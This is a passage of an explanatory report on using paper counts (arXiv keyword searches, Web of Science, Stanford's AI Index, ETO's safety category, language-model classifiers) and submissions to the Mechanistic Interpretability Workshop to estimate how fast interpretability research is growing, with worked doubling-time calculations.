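# Paper and workshop submission counts as measures of growth in interpretability research

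## What a count of papers can say about a research field

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights. Its developers design the training procedure that adjusts those weights, but they do not write the resulting computation and often cannot describe it. Interpretability research has no membership roll, so people estimate its growth by counting papers. Some search for keywords on arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that authors post publicly without waiting for peer review). Others count the papers a conference files under interpretability, or the submissions to a specialised workshop. The programme chairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), reported in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the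 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* that submissions rose from 143 to 320 to 801 over three editions.

A paper count is an indicator, meaning an easily counted quantity that stands in for one that is hard to observe. An increase from 143 to 801 does not necessarily mean that the field itself is more than five times as large as it was, because the count also depends on what the organisers let in, how many papers each author writes, and what authors choose to call their work.

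### Interpretability, explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability

Interpretability is the broadest of the three terms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. Researchers were doing this work before it had that name. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman analysed the internal states of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. Much of the later work on language models used probing, which Belinkov and Glass (2018) explain in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*. A researcher freezes a trained network, runs it on text labelled with linguistic information such as parts of speech, and records the network's activations, the numbers it computes along the way. The researcher then trains a second, simpler classifier to predict the labels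 from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the network, though the network may not use it. Belinkov and Glass list three names for this method: "auxiliary prediction tasks", "diagnostic classifiers" and "probing tasks". A search for one of these phrases can miss papers that use the others, and a search for "interpretability" can miss all of them.

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the older academic field of methods for explaining a model's decisions to people. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) dates the term to 2004. Typical XAI methods, such as SHAP and LIME, score how much each part of the input mattered to a decision, for instance which entries on a loan application led to a refusal. The distinction between XAI and interpretability is not firm. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) finds that some authors explicitly distinguish the two terms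 while others use them interchangeably. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) defines them differently but then follows common practice and uses them interchangeably. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 practitioners, 7 of whom treated the terms as interchangeable, though 10 tied interpretability to understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. A keyword search on "interpretability" will therefore include some XAI papers and miss others that do the same thing, depending on which term their abstracts use.

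Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal weights and activations. Chris Olah coined the term and first used it publicly in a series of web posts by OpenAI researchers that began in 2020, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), which also shows that the term's meaning has since drifted. Barez and colleagues apply two tests. The analysis must engage with the model's internals, and it must support causal claims by intervening on them, for example by switching a component off and observing what changes. These tests exclude SHAP and LIME, as well as a plain probe unless someone uses what it found to alter the model's behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a stricter definition, under which a valid explanation must refer to real entities inside the model, trace a step-by-step causal chain and yield testable predictions. In *Workshop on Mechanistic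 Interpretability*, 2026 workshop organisers Lee and Arcuschin Moreno define the field much more broadly, as "the study of how neural networks function". A paper that only trains a probe therefore counts under the workshop's definition but not under the two tests. Anyone who counts papers has to choose a definition, and many do so without noticing when they choose a search term.

### From preprint to proceedings

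Authors choose where their papers appear, and a paper can appear in several places. Many are posted first on arXiv, where volunteer moderators check that submissions meet basic scholarly standards but do not peer-review them. Authors can post there at any time, or not at all. Olah's early posts appeared on the web, and a count limited to arXiv omits work published only that way.

Much interpretability work goes next to workshops, which are short meetings, usually lasting a day, held alongside a large conference. The 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop set a submission deadline of May 29, sent out decisions on June 23, and met on July 27. It accepted 93 of its 143 submissions, so a count of accepted papers is about a third lower than a count of submissions. Full conferences such as ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, follow the same sequence on a much larger scale.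 Their submission totals include rejected papers, which authors can send to the next conference, where they count as new. Acceptance totals avoid most of that repetition but depend on how many papers the organisers are willing to take. Accepted conference papers are then published in the proceedings, the permanent record, which for ICML is the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research. A paper can appear in proceedings months after its preprint, so a count of proceedings papers may place it in a later year than a count of preprints.

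Whether a paper can appear in more than one of these lists depends largely on whether a venue is archival, meaning that it publishes its papers in proceedings. A paper presented at a non-archival venue can still be published elsewhere. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, offers both options in its 2026 *Call for Papers*. Full papers of up to eight pages enter the ACL Anthology (the online library of computational linguistics) and cannot then appear anywhere else. Two-page abstracts may describe work that another venue has already published. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop is entirely non-archival, but its rules on previously accepted papers have changed. In 2024 the organisers refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. In *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), they welcomed papers accepted at ICML, as well as papers under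 review at NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences. Actionable Interpretability, a workshop at ICML 2025, had a separate track for papers the conference had already accepted and did not review them again.

A single paper could therefore be a preprint, an ICML submission, an ICML acceptance, an entry in the proceedings and a workshop submission, all in 2026. It would appear once in each list, so adding the five lists together would count it five times.

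### Researchers, effort, results and labels

If the number of papers in a field doubles, the field may have twice as many researchers, twice as much work going into it, or twice as many findings. It may also be that twice as many authors named the field in their abstracts. Any of these can be true without the others, and recent arXiv figures show how easily that happens.

Submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which also reports a sharp increase in submissions per author across open repositories. Some of the doubling, then, comes from the same people posting more. From October 1, arXiv capped each person at two new submissions a month. But the cap applies only to the person who submits, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out, so large collaborations can take turns.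 Five coauthors could in principle post ten papers a month with all five names on each. In October, the first month under the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

Effort is harder to measure than headcount, and researchers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, have struggled with this for decades. *Testing the trade-off between productivity and quality in research activities* (2018) measures productivity as papers per scientist, without adjusting for hours worked, because no such data existed for individuals. *Nonlinear Journal Prestige Normalized Productivity* (2026) reports the view that a simple count is only a surrogate for productivity, since it reflects neither the quality of the research nor the labour behind it. AI tools make it even harder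 to compare effort in 2026 with effort in 2024, because if a paper takes half the work it used to, twice as many papers take the same total work. *The elephant in the room* (2016) recommends that bibliometricians explore wider use of input data. For a research field, that would mean staff numbers and budgets, which people lack when they resort to counting papers.

A rise in papers may not mean a matching rise in results, because researchers can slice one study into several articles. Gault (2026) reported that arXiv has seen more of these "salami" papers. *Assessment and support of emerging research groups* (2018) quotes the bibliometrician Henk Moed, who holds that above a certain minimum, differences in publication counts cannot be read as differences in performance. Moed adds that such counts have limited value in the private sector, which matters for interpretability because companies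 like OpenAI and Anthropic do some of its best-known work. *A review of the characteristics of 108 author-level bibliometric indicators* (2014) warns that a count alone gives a distorted picture of a researcher's output and does not show how much each author contributed.

Most of these warnings concern individuals and research groups. Across a whole field, some of the distortion should average out, because authors who pad their publication lists may be offset by others who hold work back. Changes that push everyone in the same direction over time do not average out. These include papers becoming easier to write and shifts in which names are fashionable. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that money and social standing now give established language researchers a reason to adopt the word "mechanistic". A keyword count most directly measures attention to a label.

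### Taking the count apart

A simple formula keeps these influences separate. Start with A active researchers, meaning everyone who signs at least one paper in the field in a given year. If each signs w papers on average, there are A × w signatures. Each paper uses up k of them, where k is the average number of authors per paper, so the field produces A × w / k distinct papers. A count captures only a share r of these, and it counts each captured paper d times on average. It also picks up F items that do not belong to the field at all. The count C is then

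C = (A × w / k) × r × d + F

Dividing by k keeps a paper from being counted more than once. *Testing the trade-off* does the same for individuals and calls it fractional productivity. Each author of a five-author paper gets a fifth of the credit, so the shares add up to one paper. Under whole counting, all five get full credit, so adding up their publication lists counts the paper five times. *Nonlinear Journal Prestige Normalized Productivity* stresses that neither method is neutral, but only the fractional total matches the number of papers that exist.

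In a hypothetical field, 1,000 researchers each co-author 1.5 papers a year, and each paper has five authors, so the field produces 300 papers a year. The table below shows the paper count in a starting year and in two possible later years.

| | Starting year | Later year, same researchers | Later year, twice the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (A) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Papers signed by each (w) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
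| Authors per paper (k) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Distinct papers | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Share captured (r) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Times counted (d) | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Items that do not belong (F) | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| **Count (C)** | **140** | **294** | **260** |

In the middle column, the count more than doubles although nobody has joined the field or written an extra paper. Of the 154 additional items, 60 come from better capture, as could happen if researchers switched from the term "probing" to "mechanistic interpretability". Another 54 are repeats, which can appear when someone adds a workshop's list to arXiv's. The other 40 are strays. In the right-hand column, the field has doubled, but the count is lower than in the middle column.

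### Precision, recall and doubling time

Two standard measures describe how good a count is. Recall, which is r in the formula, is the share of the field's papers that the count includes. Precision is the share of the counted items that belong to the field. It is 86% in the starting year (120 of 140 items) and 80% in the middle column (234 of 294). If both measures and d are known, the formula can be reversed. Multiplying the count by its precision and dividing by r × d gives 300 papers for both years.

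Precision is fairly easy to estimate, since someone can read a random sample of the counted papers and see how many belong. Matching titles and authors gives d. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on papers the count missed, and finding those takes a separate list compiled another way. Both measures also depend on how the field is defined. For example, a SHAP paper belongs in a count that includes explainable AI but not in a count of mechanistic interpretability.

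Growth is usually quoted as a doubling time, the time a count takes to double at a constant rate of growth. If a count rises from C₁ to C₂ over a period t, the doubling time is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(C₂ / C₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Boboris also gives arXiv's total for September 2016, which was 9,869. From then until September 2024 the server's monthly submissions doubled about every seven and a half years; over the next two years the doubling time was about 25 months. That second figure is a useful yardstick, because a topic whose preprints double every 25 months over the same period has only kept its share of the server. Any two points will produce a doubling time, however, whether or not growth between them was steady. If the middle column of the table came one year after the starting year, the invented field would show a doubling time of eleven months.

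An inaccurate count can still give the right growth rate. If it captures 40% of the field's papers every year, duplicates papers at a constant rate, and includes a constant share of irrelevant papers, these errors cancel when one year's count is divided by another's. Low recall therefore matters less for measuring growth than changes in recall. Similarly, w and k don't affect estimates of growth in the number of researchers if they stay constant. But if authors start signing more papers each, or working in smaller teams, the number of papers will grow faster than the number of researchers.

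## Counting papers on arXiv and in classified databases

Searching arXiv for "mechanistic interpretability" returns a count of papers. Calculating a growth rate also requires deciding which terms to accept, where to look for them, and what to divide the count by. Different choices can produce very different growth rates for the same research.

### Building a keyword count

Explainable AI, like probing, goes by several names, so a keyword count has to include "explainable AI", "explainable artificial intelligence" and "XAI". Short search strings can also match unrelated words. Shape of Code, a personal blog that tracks AI papers in arXiv's software engineering category, accepts "ai" only with a space before it and a space or punctuation mark after it. Otherwise, every abstract containing "training" or "domain" would match.

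Grouping related phrases also takes judgement. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tracked topics across 80,814 papers that five large AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. They used software to pick out representative phrases from titles and author-supplied keywords, then merged close variants. For 2025 they report about 1,296 papers under the single label "large language models", but 3,720 with any keyword containing "language model". Reinforcement learning had about 595 papers under its main label and about 1,202 once they added its subtopics.

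The next decision is which parts of a paper to search. A title search finds papers whose stated subject is the topic. Adding abstracts brings in papers that mention it as one of several themes, and a full-text search also brings in papers that merely cite work on it. Each step raises recall and tends to lower precision. Searching more text can also change the measured growth rate, because authors may start to mention a fashionable term in their abstracts without making it their subject. arXiv's search covers titles and abstracts but not the body of a paper, so most counts leave out the full text.

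arXiv sorts papers into subject categories, such as cs.LG for machine learning and cs.CL for language. Every paper has one primary category, and its authors can cross-list it in others. An interpretability paper about a language model could easily sit in three of them. MoClaw, a company blog that charts arXiv's AI categories, warns that cross-listings make it count a meaningful share of papers twice. The remedy is to count each arXiv identifier once, or to use primary categories only. Leaving a category out matters as well. MoClaw omits computer vision, which would add roughly 50% more papers a year to its totals.

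Each paper also needs a date. arXiv keeps every version, and authors often post revisions months later, so the date of the first version is the sensible choice. But the search runs on the latest abstract. If a 2025 revision adds the words "mechanistic interpretability" to the abstract of a 2023 paper, the count for 2023 goes up by one. A search in 2026 can therefore return more papers for 2023 than the same search did in 2024.

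The last step is to divide the count by the total number of papers in the same categories or venues. Khanbayov and Kurban found 13 papers labelled "mechanistic interpretability" in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The five conferences accepted 12,121, 14,399 and 19,800 papers in those years, so the label's share rose from 0.11% to 0.19% to 0.51%. From 2024 to 2025, the count grew 3.7-fold but the share grew only 2.7-fold, because the conferences accepted more papers overall.

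### Published counts by phrase

Most published yearly counts for these phrases come from collections other than arXiv. The fullest set is in *Unboxing the Black Box*, a review of mechanistic interpretability by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025). They searched for exact phrases in Web of Science, a commercial index mainly of journals and conference proceedings. The table shows their figures beside the conference counts.

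| Phrase or label | Source and collection | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "explainable artificial intelligence" | Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, Web of Science | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 | – | 54% |
| "interpretable artificial intelligence" | Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, Web of Science | – | 51 | 64 | – | 25% |
| "mechanistic interpretability" | Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, Web of Science | 3 | 9 | 23 | – | 156% |
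| "mechanistic interpretation" and "machine learning" | Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, Web of Science | 1 | 2 | 5 | – | 150% |
| "mechanistic interpretability" | Khanbayov and Kurban, five conferences | – | 13 | 27 | 100 | 270% |

The literature on explaining AI models therefore grew by 25%, 54% or 156% in 2024, depending on which phrase is searched in the same database. Near-synonyms can also return very different numbers of papers. "Interpretable machine learning" returned 960 papers for 2024, fifteen times as many as "interpretable artificial intelligence". For the word "interpretability", Khanbayov and Kurban report only that the highest yearly count between 2023 and 2025 was 4.4 times the 2022 count.

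None of these series reaches 2026, and there does not seem to be a published yearly count of papers that use the phrase "sparse autoencoder". A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features, hoping that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise. It is among the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability. A count of the phrase would need careful filtering to remove unrelated papers, since engineers were using sparse autoencoders on images and sensor data long before anyone applied them to language models.

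Web of Science lists very few papers on mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka explain that many researchers do relevant work without using the term, and that much of the early work appeared on blogs and forums that no academic database indexes. They call this problem "exclusion". They call the opposite problem "broadness". Biologists, physicists and engineers also write about mechanistic explanations, so searches for the phrase also return papers unrelated to neural networks. Most results in PubMed, the medical database, were of this kind, including one that combined machine learning with mechanistic models of a brain tumour. In the terms of the previous section, Web of Science had good precision but poor recall, and PubMed had poor precision. For their main charts, they chose a third database, Scopus, included preprints, and also required the words "machine learning".

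They report 24 Web of Science papers in total for "mechanistic interpretability" on April 17, 2025, but their yearly figures for 2022 to 2024 add up to 35. Either the query or the database must have changed between searches, so the counts may be hard to reproduce.

*Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for interpretability research, suggests how much a phrase search can miss. The system's developers selected work from OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research, if it fitted a taxonomy of mechanistic interpretability, regardless of its wording. They also added research blogs that academic databases leave out, for a total of about 13,000 papers and posts. The total covers many years, and the selection may well be generous. Even if only one in ten of those items belonged to the field and dated from 2022 to 2024, Web of Science's 35 papers would be less than 3% of them.

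### Growth from a small base

Percentage growth is very large when the starting count is close to zero. Web of Science listed two papers for "explainable artificial intelligence" in 2017, 22 in 2018, and 1,963 in 2024. Growth to 2024 was about 98,000% measured from 2017, about 8,800% from 2018, and 110% from 2022.

A few papers can also change a growth rate greatly when the starting count is small. From 2022 to 2024, the annual count for "mechanistic interpretability" rose from 3 to 23, or 667%. If Web of Science had indexed two more of these papers in 2022, the growth would have been 360%. Two more papers on explainable AI in 2022 would have left its growth at 110%. The annual count rose by 1,029 papers for explainable AI and by 20 for mechanistic interpretability.

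Doubling times are less dramatic and easier to compare. Over those two years, the explainable AI count doubled about every 22 months and the mechanistic interpretability count about every 8. The second figure is still uncertain, since the same two extra papers would have raised it to 11 months. The newer phrase was probably spreading faster than the older one, but it is hard to say how much faster from a base of three papers. Some of the spread may also come from authors adopting a new name for work they already did.

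Fast early growth often does not last. Khanbayov and Kurban tested a rule for spotting topics about to surge. A topic had to be recent, to have grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years, to appear at three or more of the five conferences, and to have between 5 and 300 papers a year. They set the thresholds on data up to 2021 and applied the rule to 223 topics as they stood in 2022. It flagged 71 topics, of which only 19 (27%) went on to triple by 2025, twice the 13.5% rate among all 223 topics. The rule missed "interpretability", which did more than triple, because the word was too old to count as recent.

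Mechanistic interpretability meets all four conditions in the 2025 data. Khanbayov and Kurban project 300 to 500 papers a year at the five conferences by 2027. They expect a surge, but they do not assume that the latest growth rate will continue. Repeating the 3.7-fold rise twice would give nearly 1,400 papers.

### The Stanford AI Index

Some counts try to sort papers by subject. The best known is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The count covers "responsible AI" papers accepted at six conferences: ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS and AAAI, which cover AI generally, and the smaller AIES and FAccT, which specialise in ethics and fairness. One of its four subtopics is transparency and explainability.

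| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability papers | 134 | 189 | 231 | 393 | 355 | 405 |

The subtopic grew by 14% in 2025 after shrinking by about 10% in 2024, so its net growth from 2023 to 2025 was 3%. Over the same period, Khanbayov and Kurban's count for mechanistic interpretability rose almost eightfold.

Much of the difference comes from the method. According to the report's appendix, Stanford HAI first collects papers that contain words from a fixed list. For this subtopic the list includes "interpretability", "explainable AI" and "transparency", but also "causality" and "audit". People then check the papers that matched the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", and a language model classifies the rest by title and abstract. Both checks can only remove papers, so a paper on sparse autoencoders that contains none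 of the listed words is never counted.

The total also combines newer interpretability work with older work on explainable AI, transparency and causality, so growth in one area can be hard to see when another is flat. The language model's check might reject some mechanistic papers. For example, a study of how a network adds two numbers is interpretability research, but a reader may not consider it responsible AI. Stanford HAI publishes no error rate for either check, so the size of this effect is unknown.

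A paper can fall under more than one subtopic, so the four subtopics for 2025 add up to 1,756 entries for 1,521 distinct papers, an overcount of 15%. The totals look stable from one edition to the next. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave 992 responsible AI papers for 2023 and 1,278 for 2024, and the 2026 edition repeats both numbers.

### The Emerging Technology Observatory

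The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers a much broader set of papers. Its Research Almanac covers English-language AI articles from a corpus of hundreds of millions of scholarly records, but has no separate figure for interpretability. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes explainability in the AI safety category, along with robustness, bias, alignment with human values, and the testing and monitoring of deployed systems.

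The Observatory built the category in stages. Analysts at the Georgetown centre labelled a set of articles by hand. The team then wrote simple rules for guessing whether an article concerns AI safety, kept those with a precision of at least 74%, and used them to roughly label a much larger set. Finally, it trained a classifier on the rough labels and ran it over the whole collection of AI articles. The 74% is the minimum precision of each rule and does not measure the accuracy of the finished classifier.

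Most of the rules were based on keywords, but the team also used other clues, including the year of publication. If a rule treats recent articles as more likely to be about safety, some of the growth the classifier finds was already in its training labels.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023 and growth of 312% between those two years, a doubling time of about 29 months. Safety remained at about 2% of all AI research because the rest of AI also grew. According to the post, the classifier sometimes produces false positives, so the numbers should be treated as estimates.

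The Almanac now covers 2019 to 2024. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles altogether. Growth was 66% for the United States, 365% for China and 1,481% for India. India's figure also reflects a small base, since Indian authors wrote 2,327 articles over the six years, about a fifth of the American number.

Growth rates are safer to calculate within one edition of the Almanac than across editions. In the earlier post, American authors had 30% of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500. On the newer page they have 11,829, although its window drops 2018 and adds 2024, when the field was much larger. The improved data on authors' affiliations that the Observatory mentions in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* is a more likely cause of the drop than withdrawn papers.

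These figures suggest that safety research in the broadest sense has been doubling every two to three years, but they cannot distinguish growth in interpretability from growth in other areas, such as work on bias.

### Language models as classifiers

Researchers can now have a language model read every title and abstract in a collection instead of using a keyword list. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) did this for 168,331 papers from 77 computer science and engineering conferences, looking for work related to large language models. It found 503 such papers in 2019, 2,027 in 2022, 3,854 in 2023 and 7,109 in 2024.

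A keyword count of papers on the same subject rose faster. At their five conferences, Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year with a "language model" keyword up to 2022 and 944 in 2023, a rise of more than 2.7-fold in a year when the classifier's count rose 1.9-fold. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies cover different conferences, but the difference is what one would expect if many papers dealt with language models before the phrase became a standard keyword. A method that recognises those earlier papers starts from a higher base and finds slower growth.

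*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the classifier count closest to interpretability. It covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 through ICML 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety, which here means risks from advanced or misaligned systems; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields.

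Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, with NeurIPS 2026 not yet counted. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers, and it overtook work on resisting adversarial inputs in 2023.

The post gives only an all-years total for interpretability, 657 papers, but the yearly safety figures show how many of these must be recent. The model classified 215 papers up to the end of 2023 as safety papers of any kind. Even if all of them were about interpretability, at least 442 of the 657, about two-thirds, date from 2024 or later.

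This total leaves out most explainable AI, which has its own class, whereas the Observatory's safety category includes it. The two counts therefore measure different things under the same name, and the boundary between them divides what this report calls interpretability. The post describes that boundary as inherently fuzzy. It includes the instructions given to the model and the model's reasoning for each paper, so that others can check individual decisions, but it gives no overall error rate.

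The model labelled only 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety research, so it wrongly labelled at most 0.33% of them as such. At that rate, it would have wrongly labelled about 40 of the 11,979 papers from 2026, far too few to explain a count of 999. The error rate could have risen since 2019, though. If more abstracts on other topics now mention safety, a model that reads only titles and abstracts may mislabel those papers as safety research.

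Measured growth also depends heavily on how the field is defined. Stanford HAI's AI Index reports that responsible AI has stayed at around 8% of accepted papers at these same three conferences since 2019, while the LessWrong post reports that safety's share grew about 25-fold. Both can be right, because privacy and fairness research was already well established in 2019, but hardly anyone was publishing on risks from advanced AI at these venues.

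The study also searched each paper's affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of established safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text could be retrieved. The search misses an estimated 10% or so of links, too few to change the conclusion that most of the growth came from researchers outside the organisations on the list. They may be newcomers to the subject, or people whose existing work now fits the description of safety research.

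The study's main limitation is its choice of venues. It leaves out workshops, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears, and covers only papers that passed review.

### Changes in arXiv itself

arXiv is broader than any of these conferences, but it has not stayed the same from year to year. TextQuery, a data site, puts the number of papers posted there at about 105,000 in 2015 and 244,000 in 2024. At the pace of the record month of October 2026, a full year would bring more than 500,000 submissions.

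A count of interpretability preprints therefore needs a denominator, and arXiv's total is a poor one. MoClaw finds that arXiv's AI-related categories grew between 4-fold and 13-fold over the period it covers. A topic concentrated in the fastest-growing category would need 13-fold growth to keep its share of that category, while the same growth in the slowest-growing category would more than triple its share.

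On October 31, 2025, arXiv also announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles (surveys of existing work) and position papers (arguments for a point of view) only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. The Decoder reported that authors must include proof of acceptance with their submission, and that arXiv will probably reject papers without it. arXiv made the change because it was flooded with such papers, many of them written with AI. According to 404 Media, arXiv described many of the reviews as "little more than annotated bibliographies".

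Keyword counts from before and after arXiv's November 2025 rule on reviews and position papers are not directly comparable. A review of explainable AI could previously enter the count as soon as it was finished, but now it enters months later or never. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite the growing number of review articles as a sign of rising interest in mechanistic interpretability, and the rule reduces how many of these articles the count includes. If reviews and position papers made up a tenth of a topic's preprints, and all of them disappeared while everything else grew by 30%, the count would grow by only 17%. Growth would appear to slow more in topics with many surveys.

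Other restrictions apply to authors. In 2026 arXiv tightened endorsement, the system under which an established author vouches for a newcomer, and it now penalises people who submit AI-written text without checking it. Stricter endorsement delays or turns away first-time authors, some of whom do sound work, so arXiv counts will understate growth in a field that grows mainly by attracting new people. Penalties for unchecked text should improve precision by removing papers that never deserved counting, but only where moderators notice the problem. The cap on submissions per person complicates monthly figures, because a paper finished in October may not appear until November.

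All of these rules reduce the number of papers arXiv accepts, while AI writing tools increase the number people submit. A keyword count that runs through 2025 and 2026 combines both effects. The rule on reviews is the easiest to correct for, at least roughly, by removing reviews and position papers from every year, including the years before the rule. There is no similar correction for endorsement and AI-written text, because nobody can count the papers that arXiv would have rejected in 2023 under the rules of 2026.

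## Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2024 to 2026

Counting submissions to a specialised workshop requires no search terms, because authors decide for themselves whether their papers belong there and the organisers know how many they received. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has run three times, at ICML 2024 in Vienna, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026 in Seoul, and submissions more than doubled from each edition to the next. But the editions were not evenly spaced and their rules differed, so the totals need adjusting before they can be used to calculate a growth rate.

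| | ICML 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission deadline | May 29, 2024 | August 22, 2025 | May 8, 2026 |
| Workshop date | July 27, 2024 | December 7, 2025 | July 10 or 11, 2026 |
| Submissions | 143 | 320 | 801 |
| Acceptances | 93 | – | about 200 in person, plus virtual posters |

The organisers do not seem to have published an acceptance total for 2025.

### Doubling times

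The deadline is the best date to attach to each total, because that is when authors had to have a paper ready. The first two deadlines were 450 days apart, or 14.8 months. The organisers kept to the second one: in the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), sent the day before, they ruled out an extension. The next deadline came only 259 days later, or 8.5 months. Putting these intervals into the doubling-time formula gives:

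First interval: T = 14.8 × ln 2 / ln(320 / 143) = 14.8 × 0.693 / 0.806 ≈ 12.7 months

Second interval: T = 8.5 × ln 2 / ln(801 / 320) = 8.5 × 0.693 / 0.918 ≈ 6.4 months

Submissions therefore doubled about every 13 months until August 2025 and about every 6 months after that. Over the whole 23.3 months, they grew from 143 to 801, doubling about every 9 months.

The acceleration looks sharper when measured between workshop dates instead of submission deadlines, with doubling times of about 14 months and then 5 months. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) told its subscribers in September that NeurIPS had moved the second edition to December 7. That was 107 days after the deadline, compared with about 60 days in the other two years. The sharper acceleration reflects this longer period for reviewing papers and preparing the event, rather than a change in submissions.

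The acceleration also depends heavily on the middle figure. If submissions had grown at a constant rate from 143 to 801, the 2025 edition would have received about 427 papers, but it received 320, a quarter fewer. This could mean that growth sped up in late 2025 or that a December workshop attracts different papers from a July one, and it is hard to tell which from three data points. The nine-month figure is more reliable because it compares two summer editions at the same conference.

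Khanbayov and Kurban's conference counts for mechanistic interpretability also imply a similar doubling time of about eight months, although the two series cover different years and only partly overlap in content. Both doubling times are far shorter than the 25 months for arXiv as a whole.

### Acceptances and the size of the room

The organisers accepted 65% of submissions in 2024. The 2026 figures appear to conflict. One organiser spoke of just under 200 acceptances, about 25% of the 801 submissions, but a notification email reportedly gave an acceptance rate of 44%, which would be about 350 papers.

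Both may be right. According to the programme chairs, the workshop had a fixed allocation of roughly 200 in-person poster places, and more papers than that met the quality bar set by the area chairs, the senior reviewers who recommend a decision on each paper. Rather than reject good papers for lack of space, the programme chairs created a new tier and accepted the rest as virtual posters. If the organiser counted only in-person posters and the email's figure covered both tiers, there were about 150 virtual posters, or nearer 125 if the 44% excluded the 59 papers that the chairs rejected without review. Either number is plausible, but only a published count of virtual posters would settle it.

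The number of papers accepted in person reflects the venue's capacity more than the field's growth. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop had 200 places for posters, so it would have accepted about 200 papers in person whether 350 or 700 were good enough. ICML's call for workshop proposals offered each workshop one meeting room or exhibition hall for a single day, ending by 5 p.m. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* reports that the workshop chairs, Neu and Paquette, chose 44 workshops from 247 proposals under "strict space constraints imposed by the venue", although they thought about 70 would have made great workshops.

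The choice of total makes a large difference to the growth rate between 2024 and 2026:

| What is counted | 2024 | 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 143 | 801 | 9 months |
| All acceptances, if the 44% is right | 93 | about 350 | 12 months |
| In-person acceptances | 93 | about 200 | 21 months |

The total number of accepted papers, shown in the middle row, depends mainly on how many papers reviewers thought good enough, because virtual posters don't take up space in the room. This total grew more slowly than submissions because the acceptance rate fell from 65% to 44%. The average submission may have got worse, reviewers may have become stricter, or space may have already influenced decisions in 2024 in some way. The first explanation is probably at least partly right, since the chairs reported many low-effort, AI-written papers in 2026. But the reviewers and programme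 chairs also changed between editions, and nobody has re-reviewed the 2024 papers by the standards of 2026.

Attendance, like in-person acceptances, is limited by the size of the venue. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that the 2025 edition attracted over 600 people, which is a lot for a workshop, but one figure cannot show growth.

Submissions have no such ceiling. The organisers can receive 801 papers as easily as 143, although finding enough reviewers is harder. The number of places can still affect submissions indirectly, because some authors will not submit if they expect a rejection. Virtual posters weaken that deterrent. They probably did little to raise the 2026 total, since the organisers' April call did not mention them, but authors who now expect virtual posters may be more willing to submit to a later edition.

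### Differences between the three calls

The biggest rule change concerned papers that another venue had already accepted. In 2024, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, held at ICML that July, took papers presented at other non-archival workshops but not papers that had just been accepted to ICML itself. In 2026, it invited papers of the kind it had excluded. This raises the 2026 count relative to 2024 without reflecting any new research.

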